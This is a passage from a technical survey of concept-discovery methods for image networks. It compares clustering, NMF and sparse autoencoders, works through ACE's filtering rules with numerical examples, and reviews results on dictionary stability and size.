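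Heydari and colleagues extended PCX from classification to outlining floodwater and finding cars in drone photographs. In these tasks, relevance starts from a single predicted outline or box, so each vector describes one detection instead of a whole photograph. They divided the car detections into four groups, which turned out to be white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and a mixed group of blurry cars that made up 11% of the training examples. The groups also helped to expose a mistake in which the detector had marked a roof window as a white car. PCX flagged this detection as unusual because the pattern for white cars' side windows had contributed more than normal. This is one selected example from a pilot study whose car detector had only 435 training images, so we don't know how often PCX would catch such errors.

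### Which layer to read

The four car groups differ mainly in colour, possibly because Heydari and colleagues took the relevance scores from the detector's first block, and early layers respond largely to colour and texture. A deeper layer might have divided the same cars by type or viewing angle.

In a convolutional network, depth also determines how much of the picture each position covers. Wang and colleagues read vectors after VGG-16's third, fourth and fifth pooling steps, which they call pool3, pool4 and pool5. A pooling step shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest activation in each two-by-two block. Going by the filter sizes, a position at pool3 depends on a square 44 pixels wide, at pool4 on one 100 pixels wide, and at pool5 on one 212 pixels wide, nearly the whole height of a 224-pixel image.

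They tested the clusters from each layer as detectors of car parts, scoring each part by the cluster that detected it best. The score was *average precision* (AP), which runs from 0 to 1 and is high if the patches closest to the cluster centre show the part.

| Car part | AP at pool4 | AP at pool5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Windshield | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Rear window | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Headlight | 0.41 | 0.55 |
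| Rear light | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Front | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Side | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| **Mean** | **0.45** | **0.47** |

The clusters from pool3 did worse, presumably because a 44-pixel patch is too small to hold most parts. Wang and colleagues conclude that pool5 suits large parts such as windshields and pool4 suits smaller ones such as wheels. Most of the table fits this, but headlights, though small, did better at pool5. The cause may be merging rather than the layer, because the pool4 scores come from a dictionary in which Wang and colleagues had merged similar clusters. Before merging, pool4 scored 0.53 for headlights and 0.48 on average. Merging changed the average more than the choice of layer did, so the averages give no reason to prefer either layer. Using both still makes sense given the results for single parts, at least if the dictionary should include both wheels and windshields.

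Segments and crops weaken the link between depth and size, because the researcher enlarges each piece to fill the network's input. The choice of layer then mostly affects which kind of similarity the comparison captures. Ghorbani and colleagues compared several layers of Inception-V3 and chose a late one, "mixed_8", to balance matching colours and textures against matching objects. Dreyer and colleagues generally got better scores from deeper layers, and Bianchi and colleagues used only the last convolutional layer.

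Fel and colleagues object to fixing one layer in advance, because a late layer can merge patterns that an earlier layer keeps apart. If a concept seems to mix patterns, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where that concept is strongest and repeats the analysis on them in an earlier layer. To test this, Fel and colleagues showed people five crops and asked which one came from a different concept. After the split, accuracy rose from 61% to 67% among non-experts and from 70% to 75% among machine-learning experts, though the experts' gain was not statistically significant. When a crop belonged to both the original group and the narrower one, experts and non-experts alike placed it in the narrower group about three quarters of the time. Narrower groups tend to look more uniform however they are made, so these results are stronger evidence for splitting mixed concepts than for using an earlier layer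 to split them.

### What changes with transformers

A vision transformer divides the image into small squares, often 16 pixels wide, and turns each square into a vector called a *patch token*. With squares of that size, a 224-by-224-pixel image gives 196 tokens. In the standard design, each layer updates every token using information from all the others, and the number of tokens stays the same. Researchers can cluster the tokens as Wang and colleagues clustered grid vectors, but tokens from deeper layers don't correspond to larger patches of the image. Even in an early layer, a token can contain information from the opposite corner of the image. Displaying the original squares as examples of a concept can therefore mislead, because a token may describe much more than its square.

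Transformers make it easier to isolate a segment. Because they process a set of tokens rather than a continuous grid, a researcher can delete the tokens outside the segment without filling the gap. When Jain and colleagues removed parts of images this way from a small vision transformer, it usually kept its original prediction or changed to a related class. For example, it still classified the flatworm as a flatworm or changed its prediction to a sea slug. Its predictions also stayed evenly spread over the classes, whereas the ResNet's drifted towards mazes and crosswords. However, deleting tokens can only follow a segment's outline in 16-pixel steps, and these experiments again measured predictions, not the quality of clusters.

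Other methods are harder to transfer to different architectures. ABC, for example, needs the feature maps of a convolutional network, and Bianchi and colleagues leave extending it to transformers for future work.

### Scaling the vectors to the same length

Before clustering, researchers have to decide whether the length of a feature vector should affect how patches are grouped. For example, a layer might have only two units, one that responds to stripes and one that responds to grass. A high-contrast patch of zebra might give the vector (10, 1), a faded patch of zebra (2, 0.2) and a faded patch of grass (0.2, 2).

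The two zebra patches have the same proportions of stripes and grass, so their vectors point in the same direction. But they lie 8.0 apart, while the faded zebra and the faded grass lie only 2.5 apart. An algorithm that groups nearby points would put the two faded patches together and leave the sharp zebra on its own.

Dividing each vector by its length (ℓ₂-normalisation) corrects this. Both zebra vectors become roughly (0.995, 0.100), and the grass vector becomes (0.100, 0.995). The distance between the two zebra vectors falls to zero, and each is about 1.27 from the grass vector. The squared distance between vectors of length one is 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so the clustering now depends only on direction.

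Wang and colleagues compared clustering with and without normalisation and called it critical for their method. They suggest that the direction of a feature vector, rather than its length, carries the visual information. Applying the same scaling to single filters made almost no difference, with a mean AP of 0.37 compared with 0.38 without it. Normalisation treats weak and strong responses alike, so a nearly blank patch with the vector (0.02, 0.002) would count as a perfect match for the sharp zebra, although the patch's activations may be little more than noise. Dropping the shortest vectors before scaling avoids this, at the risk of losing some faint but genuine patterns.

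## Forming the clusters and discarding the poor ones

Once every image piece has a feature vector, the researcher groups vectors that lie close together. Wang and colleagues, Ghorbani and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues all used k-means for this. K-means returns exactly as many clusters as the researcher asks for and puts every piece into one of them, including meaningless slivers and segments that resemble nothing else, so the results need cleaning up afterwards. In ACE, this removes at least 86% of the pieces.

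### How k-means works

The aim of k-means is to make the pieces lie as close as possible to the centres of their clusters. It measures this with the sum of squared distances

J = Σₖ Σ ‖x − cₖ‖²

where cₖ is the centre of cluster k and the inner sum covers every piece x in that cluster. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Choose K starting centres, for example K pieces picked at random.
2. Assign each piece to its nearest centre.
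3. Move each centre to the average of the pieces assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no piece changes cluster.

Neither step 2 nor step 3 can increase J, so the algorithm always stops, but it may stop at a poor division. Suppose four pieces have the feature vectors (0, 0), (0, 1), (4, 0) and (4, 1), the corners of a long rectangle, and K is 2. The best division puts the two left corners in one cluster and the two right corners in the other, which gives J = 1. But if the starting centres are the two left corners, k-means puts the bottom corners in one cluster and the top corners in the other. It then stops with J = 16, because every corner is nearest to the centre of its own cluster.

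This happens a third of the time when the two starting corners are picked at random. Wang and colleagues used k-means++, a version that spreads out the starting centres by picking the first at random and each later one with a probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest centre already picked. This reduces the chance of the bad result in the rectangle to 1 in 34. Researchers also commonly run k-means from several starts and keep the result with the lowest J, but different images could still produce different concepts.

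Even the lowest possible J may not give the most useful dictionary, because J depends on how many pieces a group has. Dividing a cluster into groups of n₁ and n₂ pieces, with centres a distance d apart, lowers J by

n₁n₂d² / (n₁ + n₂)

Dividing 100 pieces of ocean into two groups of 50 therefore lowers J by 25d². Separating 5 pieces that show a buoy from 95 others lowers it by only 4.75D², where D is the distance between those two centres. If k-means can form one more cluster, dividing the ocean lowers J more unless D is more than about 2.3 times d. Common concepts therefore tend to appear in several clusters, while rare ones stay inside larger clusters.

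### Choosing the number of clusters

The lowest achievable J never rises when K increases, and it reaches zero when every piece has its own cluster. So J is useful for comparing two runs with the same K, but not for choosing K.

Wang and colleagues set K to the number of filters in the layer, which is 512 for pool4 in VGG-16. They then merged similar clusters with a greedy algorithm, which makes the best available merge at each step. They also tested smaller values of K on the same seven car parts. The "other parts" in the table are the wheel, windshield, rear window, front and side.

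| Clusters | Headlight AP | Rear light AP | Mean AP, other parts | Mean AP, all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| 256 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 512 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| 176, merged from 512 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.45 |

On average, scores improve relatively slowly as K increases, as Wang and colleagues note, but about three quarters of the gain between 64 and 512 clusters comes from the two kinds of light. Wheels scored 0.93 with 64 clusters and 0.94 with 512. A small dictionary can apparently represent the most distinctive parts of a car well without having a good entry for its lights.

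Merging removed about two thirds of the clusters, and the mean score matched that of 256 unmerged clusters, though the score for headlights fell by 0.12. For the other five vehicles, merging left between 201 and 257 clusters, so the same procedure produced dictionaries of rather different sizes.

These scores favour a large K, because only the best cluster for each part counts. A larger dictionary has more chances of a good match, and clusters that match nothing don't lower the score. A dictionary of 512 clusters could contain hundreds of duplicates and still score 0.48. Wang and colleagues warn that a large K risks overfitting, which here means forming clusters around chance features of the particular images. They suggest that the right K depends on how much data there is and how varied the object looks, but they had no way to measure that variety in advance.

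ACE uses far fewer clusters, with K = 25 for each class, and Huang and colleagues' ConceptExplainer uses 10 by default. One reason to keep the number low is that people have to read the result. *Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, 2023) found in studies with people that explanations became much less useful beyond 32 concepts. That work examined explanations built from labelled concepts. The limit applies only to what people have to read, so a researcher could form 200 clusters and show people the 20 that matter most to the prediction.

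The *silhouette score* offers an automatic way to choose K. For each piece, let a be its average distance to the other pieces in its cluster, and b its average distance to the pieces in the nearest other cluster. The piece's score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A score near 1 means the piece lies well inside its cluster, a score near 0 means it lies on a border, and a negative score suggests it belongs in another cluster. The researcher averages the scores for each candidate K and chooses the K with the highest average. Huang and colleagues do this when they cluster ACE's concepts a second time to group similar concepts from different classes, such as the white fur of white wolves and Samoyed dogs. They had 1,211 concepts from 143 classes, too many to look through one by one.

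The best K by this score depends heavily on which numbers go into the clustering. In *Clustering for Explainability*, Lambert, Soni and colleagues worked with single images and grouped the 2,048 feature maps in the last layer of a ResNet-50. When they grouped the maps by overall pattern, the average silhouette score fell from 0.75 with three clusters, the fewest they tried, to 0.52 with nine, the most. When they grouped them by the position of their highest activation, the score rose slightly over the same range, from 0.43 to 0.46. They chose five clusters, a number they call arbitrary. Other researchers choose the number of concepts by how closely the dictionary reproduces the network's output.

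### How ACE forms and filters its groups

ACE divides its 7,250 segments per class into 25 clusters, with an average of 290 segments each. Ghorbani and colleagues keep only the 40 segments nearest to each cluster's centre, so at most 1,000 segments, or 14%, remain.

The stated reason for the cut is that a piece unlike the rest of its cluster is either meaningless or shows a concept too rare to form its own cluster. But the cut keeps the 40 pieces nearest the centre of each cluster, regardless of how different the others are. A tight cluster of 290 wheels loses 250 pieces, most of which may also show wheels, while a cluster of 35 pieces loses none, even if several don't belong. The cut is a good way to pick clear examples to show people, but a limit on the distance from the centre would be a better test for outliers.

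ACE then removes whole clusters that come from too few images or have too few pieces. With 50 images, the rules in the appendix to *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* work out as follows:

| Images that contribute to the cluster | Pieces the cluster needs to survive |
|---|---|
| 26 or more | any number |
| 13 to 25 | at least 51 |
| 12 or fewer | at least 101 |

The appendix lists the cut to 40 pieces before these rules. In that order, no cluster could satisfy the last two rows, because none would have more than 40 pieces left. The researcher therefore has to count a cluster's pieces before the cut. The appendix doesn't specify whether to count its images before the cut too, and the choice can change the result. For example, a cluster of 45 pieces from 28 images passes if the images are counted before the cut. If its 40 nearest pieces come from only 25 images, it fails when the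 images are counted afterwards, because 45 pieces are too few for the second row.

The released implementation of ACE (Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues, 2019) includes an example command with a maximum of 50 images and a minimum of 30. The instructions don't define the minimum, so anyone reproducing ACE should check the filtering code. The example also uses GoogLeNet, whereas the main experiments used Inception-V3, so running it as given does not replicate the published results.

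The size rules are also fairly lenient. An average cluster has 290 segments, nearly three times as many as it needs to pass on size alone. ACE also divides every image three times, so one lawn can contribute a large segment, several medium ones and many small ones to a cluster. Three photographs with big lawns could supply 34 segments each, and these 102 segments would pass even if the other 47 images showed no grass. Ghorbani and colleagues give grass from a single image as an example of a cluster to remove. Such a cluster usually does fail, because the image would have to supply at least 101 of its 145 segments. Requiring every cluster to draw on a minimum number of different images would deal with both cases.

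ConceptExplainer makes 10 clusters by default, so the average cluster has 725 pieces and the size rules have even less effect. Huang and colleagues kept about 8.5 concepts per class, which means the filters removed roughly 15% of the clusters.

### Other clustering algorithms

Ghorbani and colleagues also tried two algorithms that don't need K, affinity propagation and DBSCAN, but they report that k-means with K = 25, followed by the filters, worked best. They don't give scores for the comparison or describe what went wrong with DBSCAN, so this is a practical recommendation rather than a measured result.

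*Affinity propagation* chooses one of the pieces in each cluster to represent it. It starts from the similarity between every pair of pieces, then repeatedly updates how well each piece would represent the others until the choice of representatives stops changing. The user controls the number of clusters only indirectly, through a setting for how readily a piece becomes a representative. In ACE, the algorithm typically produced 30 to 70 clusters, which Ghorbani and colleagues then merged by hierarchical clustering. Affinity propagation also needs a lot of computation, since 7,250 pieces form more than 26 million pairs.

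*Hierarchical clustering* usually starts with each piece in its own cluster and repeatedly joins the two closest clusters, producing a tree. A researcher who can't decide between one ocean entry and three can cut the tree at either level without rerunning the algorithm. This is an advantage over k-means for building a dictionary, because changing K in k-means may rearrange every cluster.

*DBSCAN* finds crowded regions. The user sets a radius and a minimum number of neighbours. A piece with enough neighbours within the radius forms a cluster with them, and the cluster grows through any of those neighbours that have enough neighbours of their own. Pieces that no cluster reaches count as noise. This suits a collection with a lot of junk, because the junk doesn't have to go into any cluster. DBSCAN can also keep a gradual range together, such as calm to choppy water, where k-means would split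 it. But it can link ocean to sky in the same way, through a few hazy pieces of horizon. The same radius also has to work for every concept, and one that separates two tight groups may turn a looser group into noise. Finding a good radius is especially hard with hundreds of activations per piece, because distances between such long vectors are often similar.

A *Gaussian mixture model* treats each cluster as a bell-shaped cloud with its own size and shape, and gives each piece a probability of belonging to each cloud. It suits groups that overlap or differ in spread. It also helps to spot unusual cases, because a piece can have a low probability under every cloud. Dreyer and colleagues used mixtures in PCX for this reason. However, the model needs a lot of data. With 512 activations per piece, describing the full shape of one cloud takes 131,328 numbers, too many to estimate from 290 pieces.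 The researcher has to shorten the vectors first or restrict the shapes the clouds can take.

Lambert and colleagues compared k-means with three alternatives on images from 11 ImageNet classes, using five clusters per image. The first column of scores is for maps grouped by overall pattern, and the second is for maps grouped by where their activation is highest. Birch is a variant of hierarchical clustering that summarises the data before joining clusters.

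| Algorithm | Silhouette, overall pattern | Silhouette, position of peak | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Birch | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Hierarchical | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Gaussian mixture | −0.03 | 0.32 | 0.73 |

The comparison favours k-means because the silhouette score is higher for compact, well-separated clusters, which k-means is designed to produce. A mixture that correctly described a small dense group inside a large loose one would score badly. Lambert and colleagues also grouped the maps within one image, whereas a concept dictionary is built by grouping pieces from many images, and they didn't ask people to judge the groups. The results suggest that k-means and hierarchical clustering perform similarly, so using the tree sacrifices little quality, but we can't tell from them whether mixtures make worse dictionaries.

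### Recognising a bad group

A cluster drawn mostly from one image is the easiest failure to detect. It may have a hundred nearly identical pieces and look excellent, since pieces of the same lawn in the same light look alike. The problem shows up in the number of images that contribute to the cluster and the share of pieces that come from the largest contributor. Both are worth checking again after the cut to 40 pieces, because those are the ones people will see.

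Near-duplicate clusters are harder to judge. ACE's clusters of wavy, calm and shiny ocean had similarly high importance scores, and Ghorbani and colleagues left open whether the network represents the three surfaces differently. K-means may have caused the split, since minimizing J tends to divide whatever is common. But similar clusters can also reflect real differences. Wang and colleagues found several clusters for each car part, typically covering different areas of it. In work they were still preparing, combining these clusters improved detection by 0.25 AP on average. Many of their clusters were also specific to one viewing angle, so one wheel cluster might show wheels from the side and another might show them at a slant.

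Merging every similar pair is a poor default, given the 0.12 that headlights lost. It is safer to keep the clusters separate and list them under a shared heading, so that a reader sees a single ocean concept and the detectors for all three surfaces remain available. Merging makes more sense if the two centres are closer together than two typical pieces within either cluster, and people can't tell the two sets of examples apart.

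Incoherent clusters contain pieces with no obvious common feature. Ghorbani and colleagues say that they were rare and attribute them to errors in segmentation, clustering or the similarity measure. None ranked among the five most important concepts for any of the 100 classes. This isn't surprising, because a random mixture rarely gives the consistent direction that the importance test requires. A cluster that combines one important pattern with several unimportant ones could score low for the same reason, and the important pattern would go unnoticed.

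A cluster's best examples can hide its incoherence, because the patches nearest the centre are the most likely to match. Wang and colleagues therefore showed six random patches from each cluster's best 500 beside the best six. They also averaged the outlines of all 500 patches. The sharpness of the average shows whether the patches share a shape. The length of the cluster's centre, c, is another check. For vectors scaled to length one, the average squared distance from the centre is 1 − ‖c‖², so a length close to 1 means the cluster is tight. A cluster with a shorter centre needs inspection but may still be useful.

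Some clusters seem incoherent because people and networks divide things differently. One of Wang and colleagues' clusters contained both side windows and front windows. These look much alike, so the cluster is a reasonable visual concept, although no single word describes it. When Wang and colleagues let each cluster stand for up to four similar parts, many that had seemed poor detectors scored much better. Most of the rest showed background such as sky or railway tracks, and a few had no clear interpretation.

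Poor clusters can also come from the images. For ImageNet's "tiger cat" class, Huang and colleagues describe many of the groups as random or incomprehensible patches, and conclude that GoogLeNet had not learned a sensible concept of the class. But they also found mislabelled tigers in the class, and a sample that mixes two kinds of animal may produce confused clusters even if the network distinguishes the two quite well. Checking the class labels and clustering again would help to show whether the problem lies in the network or the images.

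The last kind of failure, losing a rare concept, can't be seen in the finished dictionary because the filters have removed the concept's pieces. A rare concept can disappear from ACE because it fails the size rules, or because its pieces lie at the edge of a large cluster and fall outside the nearest 40. The remedy is to cluster the 6,250 or more discarded pieces separately. Without the pieces that dominated the first run, a small group is more likely to get its own centre. Many of the new clusters will be junk, so this is worth the effort mainly when rare concepts matter.

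### What to inspect and what to change

| Inspect | Warning sign | Change to try |
|---|---|---|
| Number of images behind each cluster | A few images supply most of the pieces | Set a minimum number of images and limit the pieces taken from each |
| Random pieces beside the nearest ones | The random pieces show something else | Raise K, or divide that cluster again |
| Pairs of clusters with close centres | People can't tell the examples apart | Merge them, then check that detection of small parts has not fallen |
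| Clusters that fail the size rules | Several show the same recognisable pattern | Lower the threshold or add images |
| Pieces outside the nearest 40 | They form clear groups when clustered alone | Add those groups to the dictionary |
| Results from several starts | J varies widely | Use k-means++ and more starts |
| A class with many incoherent clusters | Some of its images show a different class | Correct the labels before changing the algorithm |

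## When one image piece shows several concepts

K-means puts every image piece into exactly one cluster. But a patch from around a zebra's legs may show both stripes and grass, so assigning it to a single cluster leaves out at least one of those patterns. This is the main structural objection to clustering, since adding more images doesn't fix it. Several methods avoid the problem by describing each piece as a mixture of concepts.

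### What single assignment costs

Suppose a layer has two units, and pure stripes give the feature vector (1, 0), pure grass gives (0, 1), and a patch showing both gives (0.5, 0.5). If the k-means centres are at the two pure vectors, the mixed patch must be assigned to one of them. Either centre differs from the patch by 0.5 in each number, so the squared error is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Representing the patch as half stripes and half grass gives zero error.

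The mixed patch also shifts the centre of the cluster it joins. If the stripes cluster contains three pure patches and one mixed one, its centre moves from (1, 0) to (0.875, 0.125), so the stripes entry includes a little grass. A separate cluster for stripes with grass would fix this case, but 20 concepts form 190 pairs, and each pair can occur in many proportions. Scaling the vectors to length one doesn't help, because the mixed patch still makes equal angles with both patterns.

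A segment from SAM usually shows one object or part, but a grid position in a deep layer can easily cover several.

### One equation for four methods

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that k-means and its main rivals solve the same problem under different constraints. Put the feature vectors into a table A, with one row per piece and one column per unit. The task is to find two smaller tables, U and V, such that

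A ≈ UV

Each row of V is the feature vector of one concept. Each row of U gives the amount of each concept in one piece. In the example, the rows of V are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the mixed patch's row of U is (0.5, 0.5). Each method is designed to minimise the sum of squared differences between A and UV. For k-means, this sum is J from the previous section.

| Method | Amounts allowed in U | Concepts allowed in V |
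|---|---|---|
| k-means | a single 1 per piece, zeros elsewhere | any vectors |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | any numbers, including negative ones | vectors of length one, at right angles to each other |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | zero or positive | zero or positive |
| Sparse autoencoder | whatever a small network computes from A, with few non-zero amounts | any vectors |

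PCA has the smallest error for a given number of concepts, but its concepts can be hard to interpret. It subtracts the average vector, then finds the direction in which the pieces differ most. For the three patches above, the average is (0.5, 0.5), and the single direction (0.71, −0.71) describes everything that remains. The stripes patch scores 0.71, the grass patch −0.71 and the mixed patch 0. This one concept means "stripes rather than grass", so the mixed patch scores 0 even though it contains both. Fel and colleagues add that PCA can miss a pattern present in every image, such as the head in pictures of dogs, because the pattern doesn't vary.

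NMF allows no negative amounts, so concepts can only add to one another. It usually starts with random positive tables U and V, then alternates between improving each while holding the other fixed, much as k-means alternates between assigning pieces and moving centres.

Different sets of concepts can fit the patches equally well. Suppose every zebra patch contains both stripes and grass, in proportions from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.8). Pure stripes and pure grass then reproduce all the patches without error, but so do the two mixtures at the ends of that range. NMF may therefore return "mostly stripes" and "mostly grass" instead of the pure patterns, and which pair it finds can depend on the random start.

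### Factorisation in ICE and CRAFT

*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) adapted ACE to use NMF. Its method, ICE, takes feature vectors from the grid of the last convolutional layer instead of cutting out segments, and factorises them one class at a time. For a new image, it keeps V fixed and solves only for the amounts. Each amount belongs to a grid position, so ICE can display each concept as a heat map over the photograph. ICE can also multiply U by V to rebuild the activations, then test them by passing them through the rest of the network. Clustering did worse than NMF and PCA on this test.

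Zhang and colleagues compared the three methods in a study with 157 people. Each participant saw 15 images with one concept highlighted in each, and matched the highlighted concept to one of five from the same class, which were shown through example pictures. Guessing would be right 20% of the time, and the researchers excluded anyone who scored below that.

| Network and images | NMF | k-means | PCA |
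|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50, bird species | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF did better than k-means in every row, but the difference was statistically significant only for Inception-V3. With about 17 people in each of the nine groups, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference for the other two networks. The k-means baseline also clustered grid vectors instead of segments, which Zhang and colleagues assumed was close enough. The comparison is therefore fair to both grouping methods, but it is weak evidence against ACE as a whole, which also uses segments and filters.

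CRAFT also uses NMF, but on crops. It first averages each crop's activations over all positions, so the measured amount of stripes doesn't depend on where they are in the crop. In 2023, Fel and colleagues compared this kind of factorisation with k-means and PCA on the last layers of three networks, using ten ImageNet classes. The table gives the ranges across the three networks. "Disagreement" measures how much the concepts changed between different subsets of the images, with zero meaning no change.

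| Method | Relative error | Share of amounts that are zero | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54–0.73 | 0% | 0.38–0.43 |
| NMF | 0.57–0.75 | 44–68% | 0.14–0.17 |
| k-means | 0.66–0.84 | 95% | 0.04–0.08 |

Allowing mixtures reduced the error by 11% to 14%, depending on the network, much less than in the example with stripes and grass, where the error fell to zero. K-means gives each piece only one non-zero amount, so its figure of 95% zeros implies dictionaries of 20 concepts. Most of the error comes from this small dictionary size, because a class's activations vary in far more than 20 ways. Even PCA left an error of 0.54 or more. NMF still achieved at least three quarters of PCA's improvement over k-means, with concepts that people find much easier to recognise. K-means was the most consistent of the three.

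### Subspaces in Multi-dimensional Concept Discovery

A concept may also need more than one vector to represent it. Suppose that one unit responds to broad stripes, another to narrow stripes and a third to grass. Stripes of any width then produce vectors of the form (a, b, 0), which lie in a plane, a kind of *subspace*. K-means needs several centres to cover this plane, and each centre is listed as a separate concept.

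*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2023) treats a whole subspace, such as a flat sheet, as one concept. It replaces k-means with the algorithm from *Sparse Subspace Clustering* (2012). For each feature vector, the algorithm looks for a few other vectors whose weighted sum reproduces it. These usually come from the same subspace. The algorithm links each vector to those vectors, then divides all the vectors into groups with many links inside them and few between them. MCD then finds a *basis* for each group, a small set of directions that span its subspace.

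MCD still assigns each vector to one group when it builds the dictionary, but the bases let it later describe a patch as a mix of concepts. For example, the patch (0.3, 0.4, 0.5) splits into a stripes part, (0.3, 0.4, 0), and a grass part, (0, 0, 0.5).

This flexibility doesn't necessarily make the groups easier to understand. In the study by Grobrügge and colleagues, people were worse at matching regions to MCD's groups than to ACE's, though the two methods also divide the images differently.

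### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder consists of an *encoder* and a *decoder*. The encoder multiplies a feature vector by a table of learned weights and adds constants, which gives one amount for every dictionary entry. It then sets most of these amounts to zero, for example by keeping only the k largest in the TopK version. The decoder multiplies each remaining amount by its entry's direction and adds up the results. Training adjusts both parts until the output is close to the original vector.

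The main change from NMF is that a trained network computes U in a single pass. Researchers can train this network in small batches with standard neural-network tools, so it scales to much larger datasets. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) trained autoencoders on all of ImageNet. For DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, each pass through the data included over 250 million patch tokens. One dictionary can therefore cover every class, whereas ACE, ICE and CRAFT build a new one for each.

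A TopK autoencoder with a dictionary of 2,000 entries accounted for 89.5% of the variation in DINOv2's activations. Two variants of NMF that can handle negative activations reached 67.4% and 55.5%. Fel and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders with k-means in a different test, on collages of four objects each. There were twelve sets of collages, with 9 to 20 kinds of object per set and one dictionary entry for each kind. For each object, they looked for the entry that best indicated whether the object was present.

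K-means was right 76% to 77% of the time across four networks, and three ordinary types of sparse autoencoder were right 80% to 83% of the time. Neither result is impressive, since a detector that always answered "absent" would be right 56% of the time with 9 kinds of object and 80% with 20. The test is also close to a worst case for k-means, which has to put a picture of four objects into one cluster. But the ordinary sparse autoencoders did not separate the objects well either, even though they can represent mixtures.

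Representing an image piece as a mixture of concepts lets a researcher subtract one concept and keep the rest. Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026) did this with sparse autoencoders on six image networks in *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*. They also subtracted the concepts that two collages shared from the vector of one collage, which reduced the similarity of the two vectors in 91% to 95% of pairs. K-means doesn't allow this because it assigns each piece only one concept, so subtracting it leaves nothing.

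One disadvantage is that a dictionary entry may not resemble any real feature vector. In *Archetypal SAE*, the average cosine similarity between a TopK entry and the nearest real activation was only 0.45, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. A low figure isn't necessarily a fault, since a direction for stripes alone shouldn't closely match a patch that also contains grass. But a k-means centre is easier to interpret because it is an average of real pieces.

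### Do the same concepts come back?

If a dictionary describes how the network represents images, a second training run should find roughly the same concepts. Fel and colleagues trained each method four times on DINOv2's activations, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values. They matched the entries of each pair of dictionaries one to one and averaged the cosine similarities. The average was 0.54 for TopK autoencoders and 0.71 for an older type of autoencoder, compared with about 0.93 for the two NMF variants. They left k-means out of this comparison.

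Fel and colleagues suggest reading the 0.54 average roughly as half the concepts reappearing and half being new. The average could also be the same if every concept had a mediocre match, which would be worse. In one of their examples, the second most important concept for "rabbit" had no match above 0.58 in another run.

Their remedy, the *archetypal* autoencoder, again uses k-means, reducing the activations to 32,000 cluster centres. Each dictionary entry must then be a weighted average of those centres. A relaxed version, which lets entries deviate slightly from these averages, raised the agreement to 0.93 and still accounted for 89.3% of the variation. On the collages, archetypal autoencoders were correct about 95% of the time.

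Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, argue that the high agreement comes from the starting point. Every archetypal run began with its entries at the same k-means centres, so the dictionaries were identical before training. Ordinary autoencoders began at different random points. Brzozowski and Chung repeated the comparison using DINOv2 patches from pictures of rabbits:

| Autoencoder | Disagreement between runs | Variation accounted for |
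|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% |
| Archetypal, shared k-means start | 0.243 | 54.2% |
| Ordinary, shared k-means start | 0.068 | 57.0% |

When runs started from the same point, the ordinary autoencoder was more consistent than the archetypal one, which is strong evidence that the constraint isn't needed for agreement. Brzozowski and Chung used only a language model, Pythia-160m, to test whether the constraint helps runs from different starting points converge. Runs of both kinds moved closer together during training, but disagreement fell to about 0.17 for the ordinary autoencoder and only to 0.35 for the archetypal one. Brzozowski and Chung's image experiment covered a single class and one group of settings, and they leave open whether archetypal autoencoders have other benefits, such as the result on the collages.

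They also found that measuring agreement by cosine similarity can make two dictionaries seem to agree simply because all their entries lie near the mean of the activations. For example, centres at (10, 0) and (10, 2) have a cosine similarity of 0.98 because both lie far from the origin in nearly the same direction. Subtracting their average, (10, 1), gives (0, −1) and (0, 1), which point in opposite directions. For k-means centres in DINOv2, the average similarity between different centres fell from 0.30 to about zero after subtracting the mean of the activations.

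The evidence that k-means is stable has two weaknesses. Activations in the late layers of the networks in the 2023 comparison are mostly positive, so cluster centres from different subsets would look similar even if they represented different things. PCA subtracts the mean, which removes this source of similarity. The k-means dictionaries were also small and covered one class at a time, which makes them easier to reproduce than a dictionary of 2,000 entries for all of ImageNet. K-means is probably more consistent than a sparse autoencoder with a random start, but these studies don't show by how much.

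Results from newer methods suggest that large dictionaries can be stable. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) tested ConSDL, a sparse-coding method, on CLIP's image network. It grouped each dictionary's entries into clusters and compared the clusters' sizes across runs. The rank correlation was 0.95 for ConSDL and 0.22 for Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn several dictionaries nested inside one another.

### Is there a right number of concepts?

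A dictionary could also be the same in every run and still depend on the chosen size. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) studied this in the language models GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They use "canonical" for a set of concepts that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further, not for a typical image.

One test is to add an entry from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measure the change in error. If the error falls, the entry contributes something new. If it rises, the smaller dictionary already covered that information. In GPT-2, entries with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller dictionary tended to be new. By that threshold, 657 of the 1,536 entries in one dictionary (43%) had no counterpart in a dictionary half the size, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

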